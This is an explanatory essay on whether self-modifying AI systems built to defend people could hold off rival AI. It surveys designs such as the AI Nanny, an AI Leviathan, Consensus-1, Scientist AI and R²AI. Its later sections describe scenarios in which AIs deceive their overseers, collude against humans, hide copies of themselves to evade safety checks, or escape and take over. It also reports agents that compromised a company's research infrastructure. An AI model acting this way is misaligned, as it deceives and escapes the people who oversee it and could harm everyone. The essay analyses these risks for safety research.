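# Could self-modifying AI defenders protect humanity from competing AI systems?

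## What an AI defender is and why it might rewrite itself

An AI defender is an AI system whose main purpose is to protect people from harm by other AI systems or by those who use them. Interest in defenders comes from the prospect of a competitive AI ecosystem, in which many AI systems, under different owners or none, compete for computing power, money, users or influence. Even if a careful developer makes its own systems safe, other systems may still harm people. A defender would have to find those systems, block them, or repair the damage they cause.

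Suppose a government puts an AI system in charge of protecting its citizens from automated fraud, break-ins and sabotage, and it works well at first. Its rivals will keep getting better models, better tools and more computing power, so a defender that stays the same may eventually meet an attacker it cannot stop. But if it improves itself to keep up, the citizens will come to depend on a system that differs from the one originally tested, and it may no longer protect them.

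### One network or all of humanity

A lot depends on how much the defender has to guard. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* describes an example of a narrow job, Project Glasswing. In the project's first weeks, the company's model Claude Mythos Preview found more than ten thousand serious vulnerabilities in important software, so many that patching became the slow step. In a job like this, the software's owners know roughly what counts as a flaw, can check each fix, and can remove the model and carry on if it misbehaves.

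Nobody can list in advance all the harms a defender of humanity must prevent, and no larger organisation stands outside it to restore things from a backup. If it became strong enough to prevent any rival from challenging it, it would be a singleton, a single agent or authority with no serious competitors. A singleton would escape most of the pressure to keep changing, but people might have no way to correct it. Hendrycks (2023), in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans*, describes a similar, hopeful scenario in which one well-meaning laboratory's algorithm dominates the market as Google dominates search, so its researchers' intentions shape most or all human-level AI. He calls this scenario highly improbable. A defender that isn't a singleton is one competitor among many and has to keep up with the others.

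### Four depths of self-modification

Self-modification is a lasting change that an AI system makes to its own instructions, memory, tools, code or weights, or to the design of its successor. *Trustworthy Recursive Self-Improvement in the Era of Large Models* (Pu, Gao et al., 2026) distinguishes a reminder that a coding agent uses for one submission from a standing instruction that it keeps for later ones, and only the standing instruction modifies the agent.

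An AI agent can most easily change its instructions and memory. A language model's output depends on the text it receives, so an agent that can edit that text can change its own behaviour without any training. In Reflexion, one of the examples in *Self-Reference in Large Language Models* (2026), the agent writes a critique of its own attempt and uses it on the next one. Pu and colleagues describe a similar case, in which a coding agent keeps submitting untested patches. The agent identifies the habit, drafts an instruction to run tests before submitting, and tries the instruction on held-out coding tasks. If the instruction passes, the agent keeps it as a line of text that a person can read and delete.

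The ordinary software around the model, known as a harness, assembles the prompts, runs the tools and passes work between sub-agents. *A Theory of Reliable Self-Evolution for Agent Harnesses* (2026) splits an agent into a frozen model $M$ and a changeable state $C_k$ of prompts, tools and code. The Darwin Gödel Machine is a working example that rewrites its own code and keeps an archive of the versions it has produced. Such changes are not always easy to undo, even though the model itself stays fixed. In *EvoUndo*, Sah (2026) counted 197 changes across 600 tasks that made agents more capable but failed a check of whether the agents could safely reverse them.

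Changing a model's weights alters it more deeply than changing its instructions. The weights are the numbers, often billions of them, that training adjusts and that determine how the model responds to any input. *Safety in Self-Evolving LLM Agent Systems* (2026) lists Self-Rewarding LM as an agent that trains itself. The model generates its own training data, and a standard training algorithm then adjusts the weights to fit. Nobody can read the new weights the way they can read a changed instruction. Whatever goals a model has are presumably stored largely in its weights, so this kind of change can alter them without producing any text that a reviewer could object to.

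The deepest form of self-modification is for a system to design its successor. No system yet does this alone, but Claude does part of the work. Anthropic says that by May 2026 Claude had written more than 80% of the code the company was merging into its codebase. Axios' *Anthropic warns AI could soon help build its own successors* (2026) quotes the company on a possible near future in which each version of Claude builds the next without human involvement.

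It also matters whether a system can change *the way it changes*. Pu and colleagues write $h$ for a system's policy (what it does), $B$ for the rules that govern its learning, such as which examples it trains on, and $U$ for the procedure that revises those rules. One cycle of improvement is then

$$h_{t+1} = A_{B_t}(h_t, E_{t+1}), \qquad (B_{t+1}, U_{t+1}) = U_t(B_t, h_{t+1}, F_{t+1}),$$

where $A_{B_t}$ is the learning process under the current rules, $E$ is new experience and $F$ is feedback on performance and earlier attempts. $U$ appears on both sides of the second equation, because the procedure that revises the rules also revises itself. They reserve the name "recursive self-improvement" for systems that do this, though AI companies use the phrase more loosely for AI that speeds up the building of later AI.

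Leaving $U$ open to change is worrying in a defender. If a check such as "reject any update that makes people less safe" is inside $U$, the system can rewrite it along with everything else. In the coding-agent examples, the check is outside $U$, and the agent's objective and the standards for accepting a change stay fixed while the rest changes. It is much less clear whether a defender of humanity could have fixed parts like these.

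As of late 2026, AI agents increasingly change their own instructions, memory and tools while they work. Systems that change their own weights seem to be mostly confined to research so far. People choose the direction for successor systems, and AI does a growing share of the design work.

### How much AI research AI now does

That share helps determine how fast a defender's rivals can improve, and how fast the defender itself could. In September, OpenAI announced in *Research acceleration* (2026) that it had reached its goal of an "automated research intern", which carries out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. Before June, agents had worked fewer total hours than people in its research organisation. By mid-August, the organisation was using 3.1 agent-workdays for every human workday. The company wants an automated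 AI researcher by March 2028.

People still directed the work. Very little of what the agents wrote was high-level planning, and more than half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks needed at least one human intervention. OpenAI added that people set the research priorities and decide whether to scale, pause or deploy a system.

OpenAI published a sequel two months later, *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026). According to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents' Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026), OpenAI estimated that agents completed 46% of two-to-four-hour tasks without help in October, up from 23% in March, and 35% of four-to-eight-hour tasks, up from 13%. Unaided success varied widely by type of task, at 79% for monitoring training runs for problems and 25% for writing the code that runs finished models for users. OpenAI warned that researchers may have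 changed which tasks they hand over, so the rise does not measure capability alone. The median researcher's daily use, valued at list prices, also rose from a little over $600 in mid-August to $2,400 in October, though a shift to more expensive models may account for part of the increase.

None of these numbers measures how much faster AI itself improves. The evaluation organisation METR tried to measure this at a rival company, and its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) is probably the best evidence available. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) summarises METR's finding that capabilities at Anthropic are advancing at roughly twice their earlier rate, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times, and that AI probably accounts for most of the speed-up. Outsiders cannot check much of this because, as METR disclosed,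 Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR's researchers found most informative.

Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, estimates how much researchers' labour must speed up for AI capability to improve twice as fast. Capability depends on training compute (the computing power used for training) and algorithms, so if only the algorithms speed up, they must improve more than twice as fast, and Cotra allows for two to three times. Finding better algorithms takes both researchers' labour and computing power for experiments. If progress is proportional to the square root of each, and experiments get no extra computing power, labour must speed up by the square of that figure, or four to nine times. Ideas also get harder to find as the easy ones run out, which raises the estimate to about ten. Cotra calls this number very uncertain, and it depends heavily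 on the square-root assumption, but it is close to the twelvefold gain that Anthropic's staff informally report.

### Falling behind or changing into something else

An AI defender that never changed could quickly fall behind the systems it was meant to counter. Anthropic estimates that the length of tasks models can reliably complete doubles about every four months. Claude Sonnet 3.7 could complete software tasks that take a person about an hour and a half, and a year later Claude Opus 4.6 could complete twelve-hour ones. A defender that still ran on Sonnet 3.7 would by then have faced systems able to handle tasks eight times as long.

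Task length is a rough measure of fighting strength. How much the gap matters also depends on the offence-defence balance, which compares the resources needed to attack successfully with those needed to prevent the attack. Where defence takes few resources, an old defender might hold out for a long time, but relying on this means assuming that no future attacker will be able to overcome it.

Human engineers could upgrade the defender instead, and probably should if it protects only one network. But Anthropic expects human review to become the bottleneck once people cannot read code as fast as Claude writes it. A defender that needs approval for every change would then improve more slowly than a rival whose owner no longer requires it. In a scenario he labels speculative, Hendrycks writes that the least constrained systems will "both improve the fastest and drift the furthest" from their intended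 nature. If he is right, giving a defender enough freedom to keep up with its rivals would also let its goals drift.

Such movement can happen without any decision to abandon people. Goal drift is a gradual change in a system's goals that nobody chose, and it can happen because each update looks like an improvement on its own. Pu and colleagues cite evidence that even harmless additional training can weaken a model's safety, and they describe an experiment in which successors inherited an instruction to skip a security check. The opposite of drift is value stability, which means that a system's goals, as shown in what it does, stay the same when it modifies itself.

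Both sides of the dilemma appear in OpenAI's planning. OpenAI lists defence against dangerous AI agents among its reasons for automating research, but it also admits that it does not yet know how to reach full recursive self-improvement safely, with systems that still serve human aims. In July, after its agents had compromised its research infrastructure, the company paused one form of training on its latest models for two weeks while it tightened security. A defender that paused like this in the middle of a contest might lose because of the delay.

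Restrictions also shift resources elsewhere, even within a single firm. In the week after OpenAI imposed extra security limits on its Astra model in August, the computing power used for Astra-class training fell by 59%. Increases for other models offset about 85% of that fall. The shift would probably be at least as strong between competing firms.

Slowing the rivals down would also ease the dilemma, because a defender whose opponents improved more slowly could make its own changes more slowly and check them better. Kahn (2026) reports in *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work* that OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has called for a voluntary slowdown by AI companies, together with mandatory safety rules. But a competitive AI ecosystem may include systems whose owners ignore the rules, or that have no owner.

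### What has to hold for protection to last

Lasting protection needs four things at once:

1. The defender starts with the right goals.
2. It is strong enough to stop the rivals it meets, and it stays strong enough.
3. It keeps its goals through every change it makes to itself.
4. Those goals, if it keeps them, are enough to keep people safe.

Any of these can fail while the other three hold. Training might produce a system that appears to protect people but actually protects its owner, and value stability would then preserve the mistake. A defender can also stay faithful but lose to a stronger rival, or be strong but drift from its original values.

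The last condition is easy to overlook. A defender might always keep its goal of stopping fraud and break-ins, and stop every attempt, while people still lose their livelihoods and political influence to AI systems that commit neither.

All four apply to a lineage, meaning an AI system and all its successors and copies, because the version that people tested will not be the version that protects them ten years later. It would help if every version stayed correctable, meaning it let its authorised overseers change it or shut it down. People could then repair a bad start or reverse drift that they noticed in time. Correctability does not make a defender stronger and may weaken it, since an off-switch gives attackers another target.

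Each condition calls for different evidence. The record of AI systems that already hunt for software flaws is evidence about strength, but only against present attackers and on well-defined tasks. Experiments with self-modifying agents can show whether behaviour survives a limited number of changes, in systems whose starting goals the experimenters chose. Mathematical models can cover unlimited changes to a lineage, or competition among many lineages, but their results hold for the idealised agents they assume. Nobody has built a defender of humanity, so whether anyone could specify the right goals for one, and whether those goals would be enough, remains almost entirely a matter of argument.

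## Designs proposed for AI that protects people from other AI

Proposed designs for an AI defender of humanity differ most in how they handle the pressure to keep up with rival AI systems. A defender might prevent rivals from appearing, join with other systems to outnumber them, hold them to a treaty, check their actions in advance, or try to improve as fast as they do.

### One guardian for everyone

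The earliest designs rely on a single very powerful system. Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the first people to write at length about AI as a threat to humanity, proposed a "Friendly AI" that would be far more intelligent than people and free to rewrite itself, with goals designed to stay friendly to humans through every rewrite. *Does Humanity Need an AI Nanny?* (Goertzel, 2011) describes a companion idea of Yudkowsky's, a specialised AI that would work out a combined value system from the values and aspirations of all people.

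A Friendly AI could hold off almost any rival, because none could catch up with it. By definition, it would also have the right goals and keep them, so the only difficulty is building one. The AI researcher Goertzel wrote that nobody had any idea how to build one. If the builders got it slightly wrong, they probably couldn't correct an AI so much more intelligent than themselves.

His own proposal, an "AI Nanny", is also ambitious, but less so. It would protect people from dangerous technology, including other AI, while they worked out how to build something like a Friendly AI safely. He expects advancing technology to let small groups do more and more damage, and he doubts that governments could watch them all. The Nanny would watch them through a worldwide surveillance network and act through the robots, factories and self-driving cars it controlled. He calls its intelligence "mildly superhuman",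 by which he means roughly as far above people as people are above apes.

The Nanny's programmed goals would include reducing disease and scarcity and preventing any technology that threatened its work. It would avoid actions that a strong majority of people would oppose if they knew about them in advance. Within 200 years, it would hand control to a more intelligent AI.

The Nanny would barely change itself, because strong inhibitions would keep it from altering its goals or rapidly altering its intelligence. Goertzel accepts that it could not then become dramatically smarter, but says it wouldn't need to, because it would also stop anyone else from building a stronger AI. The AI researcher Steve Omohundro argued that almost any AI system would seek resources and power. Goertzel replies that this argument mainly concerns systems that compete with others of similar strength, and that the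 Nanny would have no equals unless someone got past its defences.

The AI Nanny has to be in place before its rivals and then catch every one of them. Either one party installs it without permission, or the most powerful governments cooperate far more closely than they do now. Both look difficult in a competitive AI ecosystem.

Locking the goals in place may also be harder than it seemed in 2011. Goertzel thought it was manageable in a system with an explicit list of goals, like the one he was building. He expected more trouble with a system whose designers poorly understood its inner workings, such as a close copy of the human brain. The inner workings of today's large language models are also poorly understood, and no programmer can find a list of goals in their weights to lock.

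According to GreaterWrong's *Nanny AI*, Luke Muehlhauser and Anna Salamon argued that a safe Nanny would require solving most, if not all, of the problems of building a Friendly AI. Goertzel finds it implausible that the Nanny could be the harder project, because it mostly avoids the deep unsolved problem of keeping goals fixed through radical self-improvement. He is probably right about that problem, but someone still has to specify what protecting people means and get a powerful machine to pursue exactly that. A machine that controls the world's factories with slightly wrong goals is dangerous even if it never changes its own code.

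### Many defenders instead of one

Hendrycks proposes an AI Leviathan, a coalition of AI systems with differing goals. Its members would give up some power in return for protection and order, and would together stop any single AI, or any person directing one, from seizing control. He takes the idea from the anthropologist Christopher Boehm, who argued that human groups resist tyrants by banding together. Weapons help these groups because a small person with a pistol can defeat a large one.

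A Leviathan, or coalition of AI systems, works only while no single agent is stronger than all the rest combined. In practice the limit is lower, because some systems will not join. If strength simply adds up and half of the remaining strength joins the coalition, a hostile AI with more than a third of the total would beat it. Hendrycks points out that power and wealth tend to concentrate at the top, and that an AI with few vulnerabilities may be very hard to destroy.

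The members could keep improving, so the coalition might keep pace with its rivals without relying on any one system. If one member drifted, the others could restrain it. This fails if they all drift the same way, which Hendrycks's own argument about natural selection gives some reason to expect.

Nobody outside the Leviathan, a coalition of people and AI systems, can switch it off. People would keep their influence by belonging to it and remaining necessary to its AI members. Hendrycks compares this to coral, which shelters algae and receives as much as 90% of the organic material they produce. He says people have little to offer advanced AI, so they would have to create the dependence artificially, for example by programming AI systems to function properly only when people are doing well. He thinks AI systems may eventually evolve a way around this dependence, and recommends it mainly as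 a way to gain time.

In *Cyber, Nano, and AGI Risks* (2017), Christine Peterson, Mark Miller and Allison Duettmann argue against having a central authority and treat trustworthy computer security as a precondition for everything else. Much of Miller's work concerns building software so that a program can affect only what it has explicitly been given access to. A program given one file cannot touch any other, however capable it is. If most of the world's software worked this way, an attacker that broke into one part would gain little, and many modest defenders could each guard their own part.

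Each owner could then correct or replace their own defender, and nobody could correct or capture all of them. If one defender's goals drifted, it would do limited harm. The approach assumes that people can replace a vast amount of insecure software before strong attackers arrive. It also protects better against break-ins than against an AI that persuades people, outcompetes them for work or helps someone make a biological weapon.

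### A treaty that enforces itself

A coalition can break up when a member decides it would do better alone. AI 2027, a forecasting scenario from 2025, describes a defender that would make leaving a coalition very hard. In the more hopeful of its two endings, the United States and China each rely on a superhuman AI. The American system serves its overseers, but the Chinese one secretly pursues its own goals. The two systems don't trust each other, so they design a third, Consensus-1, whose main purpose is to enforce a treaty between the two countries. Both countries then replace their AI chips with new ones that can run only Consensus-1.

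Even a partial replacement discourages cheating. If one country broke the deal when 30% of its infrastructure already ran Consensus-1, it would have to fight that 30% and all of its opponent's infrastructure at the same time. AI 2027 allows for hidden data centres on both sides, but once most chips enforce the treaty, a cheating country's own machines would search for them. Consensus-1 would therefore stay strong because it runs on most of the hardware, and it would not have to improve faster than every rival.

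Consensus-1 puts the treaty above any later order and any attempt to retrain it, because if one government could correct it, the other would have no reason to trust it.

But people then depend on whoever wrote the treaty. In the hopeful ending of AI 2027, the public treaty is a decoy, and the mechanism that enforces it also enforces a private bargain between the two AI systems to divide up the resources of space. In the other ending, both systems have goals that their makers never intended. Consensus-1, the AI they design, inherits their distorted values and keeps them unchanged, while the governments believe it wants both countries to flourish. In 2030 it kills almost everyone.

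A follow-up, AI Futures' *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?* (2026), adds some practical drawbacks. Making enough of the new chips takes nearly a year. For the first few months, governments have to shut down about 90% of the world's AI computing power and cut the fast cables between the remaining chips. They then lift these limits gradually, using devices that verify what each server is doing. AI Futures compares the result to citizens who submit to a government so that their neighbours can't rob them. The AI systems have good reason to trust Consensus-1, since they designed it. Many world leaders wrongly trust it too, and accept it partly because they think the treaty is much narrower than it is and partly because they see few alternatives to war.

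These stories can show how a design might fail, but not how likely it is to fail. AI 2027 does not recommend its hopeful ending, which it says rests on optimistic technical assumptions. The largest is that someone will know how to reliably give a superintelligent system a chosen goal. AI 2027 says that designing such a treaty AI is impossible today but will be easy once people have solved that problem.

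### A guardrail with no goals

One way to prevent a defender's goals from drifting is to build it without goals. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen et al., 2025) proposes a "Scientist AI" that explains and predicts but does not act. One part generates theories about the world, and another uses them to estimate how likely a statement is to be true.

As a guardrail, the Scientist AI would check an AI agent's proposed actions before the agent takes them. It would estimate the probability that an action violates at least one plausible interpretation of a safety rule, and reject the action if that probability exceeded a threshold set by people. It would also allow for uncertainty in its estimate. If the threshold were 1% and the estimate 0.5%, but the true probability could plausibly be 3%, a cautious guardrail would still reject the action.

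Bengio and colleagues give several reasons why such a system should not develop goals:

- It learns from a fixed set of data, so nothing in its training rewards it for changing the world.
- It starts afresh with each question and remembers nothing from earlier ones, which makes a long-term plan hard to sustain.
- Users can ask what would happen in an imagined world where its answer has no effect, so it has less opportunity to steer events through its predictions.
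- Its training favours short theories, and hidden goals make a theory longer. Each extra bit halves a theory's initial probability, so ten bits of hidden instructions would make it 1,024 times less likely before any evidence came in.

The last reason applies most clearly to an ideal reasoner. A real neural network only approximates one and can miss good theories. Bengio and colleagues want more research on whether goals could still emerge. Their short-term plan is also weaker than their long-term one because it adapts existing language models, which learned by imitating people and may have picked up human-like goals.

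The Scientist AI would keep up by using more computing power rather than by rewriting itself. The added power should bring its answers closer to the single correct probability that its training aims for, so Bengio and colleagues expect it to become safer as it grows. They cite evidence that current systems instead become more prone to deception as they grow. People could correct the Scientist AI more easily than the other defenders because it would have no goal that a correction could interfere with.

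A Scientist AI guardrail protects people only from AI systems whose owners install it, and some owners won't. Bengio and colleagues are also unsure that checking an agent's actions would guarantee safety if the agent hid its goals. An owner could turn the Scientist AI itself into an agent by including its outputs and new observations in the next question. Anyone who needed a defender that could act would be tempted to do this.

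### Safety measures that evolve with the threats

*R²AI* (Sun, Wang and colleagues, 2025) argues that fixed safeguards fail when new kinds of threat appear, and names Scientist AI among the approaches that would struggle. Its alternative, "Resistant and Resilient AI", imitates an immune system. A fast model screens all inputs and outputs, while a slower and more capable one handles the difficult cases and produces the responses. In a simulated "safety wind tunnel", an attacking program keeps inventing new attacks and a verifier judges whether the defences held. After a failure, the fast model patches the specific vulnerability and the slow model tries to learn a general lesson. Real-world attacks also go into the wind tunnel to train the attacker.

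R²AI is mainly a design for keeping a single system safe as it becomes more capable. It is also proposed as an external supervisor of other powerful agents, which would make it an AI defender. Apart from Friendly AI, it is the only design here in which the defender itself is meant to keep changing deeply for as long as it operates.

Sun and colleagues support this with a short argument. Let $A_t$ be the system at step $t$, and let $\mathbb{M}$ be the safety margin, the set of conditions under which a system counts as safe. They assume

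$$A_{t_0} \in \mathbb{M}, \qquad A_t \in \mathbb{M} \Rightarrow A_{t+1} \in \mathbb{M}.$$

The argument assumes that some early version is safe and that every upgrade of a safe version produces another safe version. It follows by induction that all later versions are safe. The logic is valid, but the second assumption is what a self-modifying defender most needs to prove. Even if each upgrade independently had a 99.9% chance of preserving safety, the chance that a thousand upgrades all did so would be only about 37%.

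Sun and colleagues expect that some threats will exceed the safeguards. They propose that the system then halt, use trusted older versions to diagnose the fault, redefine its safety margin and rebuild from a checkpoint that passes verification. Their argument could still hold if something detects the failure and can still halt the system. But a defender would be halting at a terrible time, just after an attack had got through. Whoever redefines the safety margin would also decide what counts as safe from then on.

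The system would form some of its own goals. Sun and colleagues think such goals can keep its behaviour consistent over long periods, but they admit that the goals may drift or target poor substitutes for safety. They propose testing the goals with simulated attacks and causal reasoning inside the same evolving loop. The checks would then change along with the goals, and both might develop the same blind spots. *R²AI* is a position paper and reports no experiment showing how often this happens.

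### Who should be able to correct a defender

Anyone who can repair a defender can also misuse it. Goertzel considers that the Nanny's builders might hide an override that makes it obey only them. He replies that people who suspected this would probably capture and torture the builders to get the password, which gives the builders a good reason not to create one. That threat would no longer deter them once the Nanny is running and can protect them. Goertzel also suggests open, international development.

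In AI 2027, a committee of ten to twenty executives and officials controls the American AI. The whole committee must approve changes to the AI's written specification, and each member can read the logs of every conversation with it. These rules make it hard for one member to plot against the others, but they don't protect outsiders if the members all agree. The committee must eventually either give up its power or use the AI to end democracy, and AI 2027 treats both outcomes as plausible.

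Overseers can also slow a defender down. AI Futures notes that an AI that defers to people on important decisions may have to wait for permission, or do without it, while a hostile AI can break laws and norms whenever that helps. A defender that acts first and explains later would be faster, but its overseers would learn about its mistakes only after it made them.

A defender that nobody can correct avoids both problems, but its errors are permanent. Goertzel raises the case in which someone spots a fatal flaw soon after the Nanny starts and nobody can undo it, and his entire reply is "Oops." He does give the Nanny a goal of staying open-minded when thoughtful people suggest that it has misunderstood its other goals, so people could correct it by persuading it. But it might misunderstand this goal too, as he concedes, and then no argument would persuade it.

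Whether a correctable defender is safer depends largely on whether its overseers are more likely to find and fix a serious mistake than someone is to capture its controls. Nobody has yet tested goals for a defender of humanity, so the first versions seem very likely to contain serious mistakes, which is a strong reason to keep them correctable.

The power to stop a defender could also be separate from the power to redirect it. Many independent bodies could each pause it, while giving it new goals would require broad agreement among them. That would make the defender harder to capture without making errors permanent. The drawback is that an attacker who deceived any one of those bodies could switch the protection off for a while, so the design works better with several defenders than with one.

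### The danger from the defender itself

Any system strong enough to protect everyone from every dangerous AI could probably overpower everyone too. The AI Nanny is the clearest example, because its surveillance network and robots would give it the tools of a dictatorship. Goertzel agrees that the idea is "odious", but he says the same of government, which he considers necessary, and he asks critics for a realistic alternative that is less odious.

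He also argues that power would not corrupt the Nanny, because "power corrupts" describes human psychology and an AI built to pursue certain goals has no reason to become greedy. Even if he is right, the Nanny could still do great harm if its original goals were slightly wrong, or if it faithfully served the few people who controlled it.

The AI Nanny's 200-year limit is meant to make the danger temporary. But the limit doesn't prevent harm in the meantime, and it works only if the Nanny keeps the goal of stepping down and a more intelligent AI exists that deserves to take over. Goertzel suggests that people could launch the Nanny again if they still hadn't solved the hard problems after 200 years, so a series of extensions that each seemed reasonable could make a temporary guardian permanent. His later article, *Should Humanity Build a Global AI Nanny to Delay the Singularity*, also considers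 a Nanny that would hold back dramatically superhuman AI forever.

Other proposals have several defenders monitor each other. Hendrycks thinks a group of AI systems with differing goals could plausibly be less risky than one powerful system, but he warns that it would be catastrophic if they cooperated against people. Differing goals may not prevent this. In the darker ending of AI 2027, the American and Chinese systems have different goals but agree to support each other against humans because both gain from the deal. Mutual monitoring seems more promising if each defender gains more from exposing a plot than from joining it, but nobody has shown how to arrange that among systems more intelligent than their overseers.

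Removing the defender's goals reduces the danger most, but it also leaves the defender unable to pursue an attacker. Bengio and colleagues face this problem too. To get stronger guarantees about powerful agents, they suggest starting with a Scientist AI that people have turned into an agent and surrounded with its own guardrails. That might well be safer than an ordinary agent, but it would have goals again, and people would need some way to know that it kept those goals.

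### What each design leaves unproved

None of the designs comes with proof of all four conditions for lasting protection, although some make a condition easier to meet.

| Design | Right goals at the start | Strong enough, and stays so | Keeps its goals | Goals are enough |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Friendly AI | Unproved; nobody knows how to build them in | Likely if it comes first | Unproved; it rewrites itself freely | Unproved; depends on combining everyone's values |
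| AI Nanny | Unproved | Unproved; it must arrive first and miss no rival | Easier, because it barely changes itself, but unproved | Unproved |
| AI Leviathan | Unproved; members have differing goals | Unproved; fails if one AI outweighs the coalition | Unproved; members keep evolving | Unproved; order among AI systems may not benefit people |
| Decentralised defence | Unproved, but one bad defender does limited harm | Unproved; needs secure software almost everywhere | Unproved, but one drifting defender does limited harm | Unproved; strongest against break-ins |
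| Consensus-1 | Unproved; its designers may deceive governments | Plausible once it runs on most chips | Unproved; the scenarios assume it | Unproved; the treaty may leave people out |
| Scientist AI | Easier, because it should have no goals, but people must still write the safety rules | Unproved; it cannot stop systems that bypass it | Easier, because it does not rewrite itself, but goals might emerge | Unproved; depends on the rules and the threshold |
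| R²AI | Unproved; its first assumption | Unproved; no experiments yet | Unproved; its second assumption | Unproved; depends on how people define the safety margin |

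## Arguments over whether defenders could hold off attackers

An AI defender that has the right goals and keeps them could still lose to attackers, and AI safety researchers disagree sharply about how likely that is.

A defensive AI would almost certainly face hostile AI systems. Byrnes (2023), in *Thoughts on “AI is easy to control” by Pope & Belrose*, expects closely supervised AI systems to share the world with others that ruthlessly seek power. Some people will want an AI that cares intensely about winning a war or making money. Others will think it unethical to build only subservient machines, and a few will build something dangerous just to see what happens. Even a few such people could cause trouble, because a harmful system can copy itself.

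### Why a good AI might lose

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that can do roughly the full range of things people can. AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes argues in *What does it take to defend the world against out-of-control AGIs?* (2022) that powerful, well-meaning AGIs could fail to stop hostile ones for several reasons.

One concern is that attack may be easier than defence. A defender of humanity has to guard every power grid, water supply and laboratory, while an attacker needs only one way in. The attacker may not even have to overpower the defender. Byrnes worries a good deal that a hostile AI might trick governments into firing their existing nuclear weapons at each other.

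People may also not trust the defender enough to let it act. If it asks for sweeping powers to stop a threat nobody else can see, it will be hard to tell whether it just wants the powers. Even when they trust it, responsible owners tend to be reluctant to use a powerful AI aggressively, and their enemies won't be.

Byrnes adds that the defender may lack resources, and that in some cases the only adequate defence is to keep the hostile AGI from existing at all, which a defender that waits for attacks can't do. He doubts that better cybersecurity, international coordination or a more resilient society would solve these problems. He leans towards thinking humanity won't survive, but says the question is very uncertain and reasonable people can disagree. He does reject confidence that the chance of a catastrophic AI takeover is as low as 1%.

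### A defender that has to obey the law

Barten and Martin (2025), in *AI offense defense balance in a multipolar world*, consider a defender that does what its owners intend, and whose owners must obey the law. A hostile AI can copy itself onto any server it breaks into, hire people with stolen money and manipulate anyone useful. The defender can't do these things, and it may not even be free to stop the hostile AI. It has legal permission to act if the hostile AI's owner agrees, but if that owner refuses, perhaps only an official police AI could step in, and only if the hostile AI was breaking a law in that country.

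Barten and Martin suggest that a defender could take the form of any of the organisations societies already use to deal with dangerous people: a private security company, a police force, an army, a security service, or a sovereign. A police AI could do more than a private one, and an army could do more still. But the more a defender is allowed to do, the more harm it could cause if someone misused it. A sovereign defender that answered to no government might need its own democratic mandate, and nobody knows whether people would give it one.

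An AI might gain control legally by buying companies, funding campaigns and making itself indispensable. A law-abiding defender would have no grounds to stop it. The defender could still strengthen the systems around the rival and compete with it, which might delay or prevent a takeover. Some owners may want their AI to take over because they believe an AI-run society would be better.

Governments could give defenders more freedom, but Barten and Martin point out that looser rules might themselves threaten people. Such rules would also be hard to pass before the public understood the danger. A defender that broke the law in an emergency might provoke an enormous backlash. In the extreme case, it could keep operating only by taking over the world itself.

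### One lost domain can be enough

Barten and Martin also propose what they call the single domain theorem, under which the whole defence fails if an attacker can win in just one domain and winning there is enough for a takeover. The domains might include hacking, manipulating people and inventing new weapons. In their example, an AI escapes from its training environment and persuades someone to copy it onto a computer connected to a weapon of mass destruction. However good the defences against fraud were, the AI could then fire the weapon once and threaten to fire again unless people obeyed.

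The conclusion follows directly from what "sufficient for a takeover" means, so calling it a "theorem" overstates it. The hard part is finding out how many such domains exist and how well a defender could hold each one.

Even very good odds wear away quickly. Suppose there are five independent domains, and the defender holds each with 99% probability in any given year. The chance that it holds all five for twenty years is

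$$0.99^{5 \times 20} = 0.99^{100} \approx 0.37.$$

So the defender would probably lose at least once. To have a 95% chance of lasting the twenty years, it would need about a 99.95% chance of holding each domain each year, which means roughly one failure per domain every two thousand years. These numbers are invented, and they assume a constant risk, so a defender that improved with experience would do better. But a defender of humanity needs a far lower failure rate than most security systems reach.

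Barten and Martin propose putting several imperfect defences in front of each attack. Security engineers call this the Swiss cheese model, because the solid part of one slice covers the hole in another. They imagine LogiCore-7, a logistics AI that passes its developer's safety tests while hiding its goal of keeping control of its network. It hides copies of itself in other systems and describes them as backups. Spot checks miss this, but cybersecurity tools and a separate system that monitors AI activity both detect odd patterns. Another AI helps a crisis centre interpret the warnings, and human operators contain LogiCore-7 before it can do much damage. Barten and Martin invented this outcome, so the story explains how layered defences work but doesn't show that they would succeed.

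The arithmetic of layers is encouraging. If three independent layers each miss 10% of attacks, all three miss only

$$0.1 \times 0.1 \times 0.1 = 0.001,$$

or 0.1%. But layers are often less independent than they look. If all three use the same language model, one trick might fool them all. Suppose such a trick works in 5% of attacks. Each layer could still miss only 10% overall, yet together they would let through slightly more than 5%, about fifty times as many as before.

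Weaknesses shared across domains have the opposite effect. If the five domains always failed in the same year, the chance of holding them all for twenty years would rise from 37% to about 82% ($0.99^{20}$), because there would be fewer separate chances for disaster. A defender therefore gains most from variety among the layers guarding a single domain.

Attackers can also try again. At a 0.1% success rate, a thousand independent attempts have a 63% chance of succeeding at least once, so it matters a great deal whether failed attempts have consequences. In *Six Thoughts On AI Safety*, Barak (2025) recalls a colleague's remark that alarms, not locks, keep burglars out of houses. An attacker facing only a lock can keep trying until one attempt succeeds, but a good alarm forces the attacker to escape notice every time, and a defender that catches an early attempt may be able to prevent the rest.

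### Good AI against bad AI

Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, gave the best-known statement of the optimistic view in 2024. He told TIME that the contest would be "my good AI against your bad AI", and that smarter, good AI systems would take down the bad ones, as police and armies do.

In the Lex Fridman Podcast's *Transcript for Yann Lecun*, LeCun expects progress to be gradual, with many developers learning to make their systems safe along the way, so no rogue AI would suddenly be without equals. He also says breakthroughs spread fast. By his account, others reproduced AlphaGo, a program that plays the board game Go, within three months, even without detailed information. He expects everyone to have an AI assistant at least as smart as the AI trying to manipulate them, and it would discard propaganda the way a spam filter discards junk mail.

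TIME's interviewer objected that police and armies have a monopoly on force, which would not exist if anyone could download a powerful AI. LeCun replied that many Americans have access to very powerful weapons too. The comparison is weak because guns can't copy themselves or design better guns.

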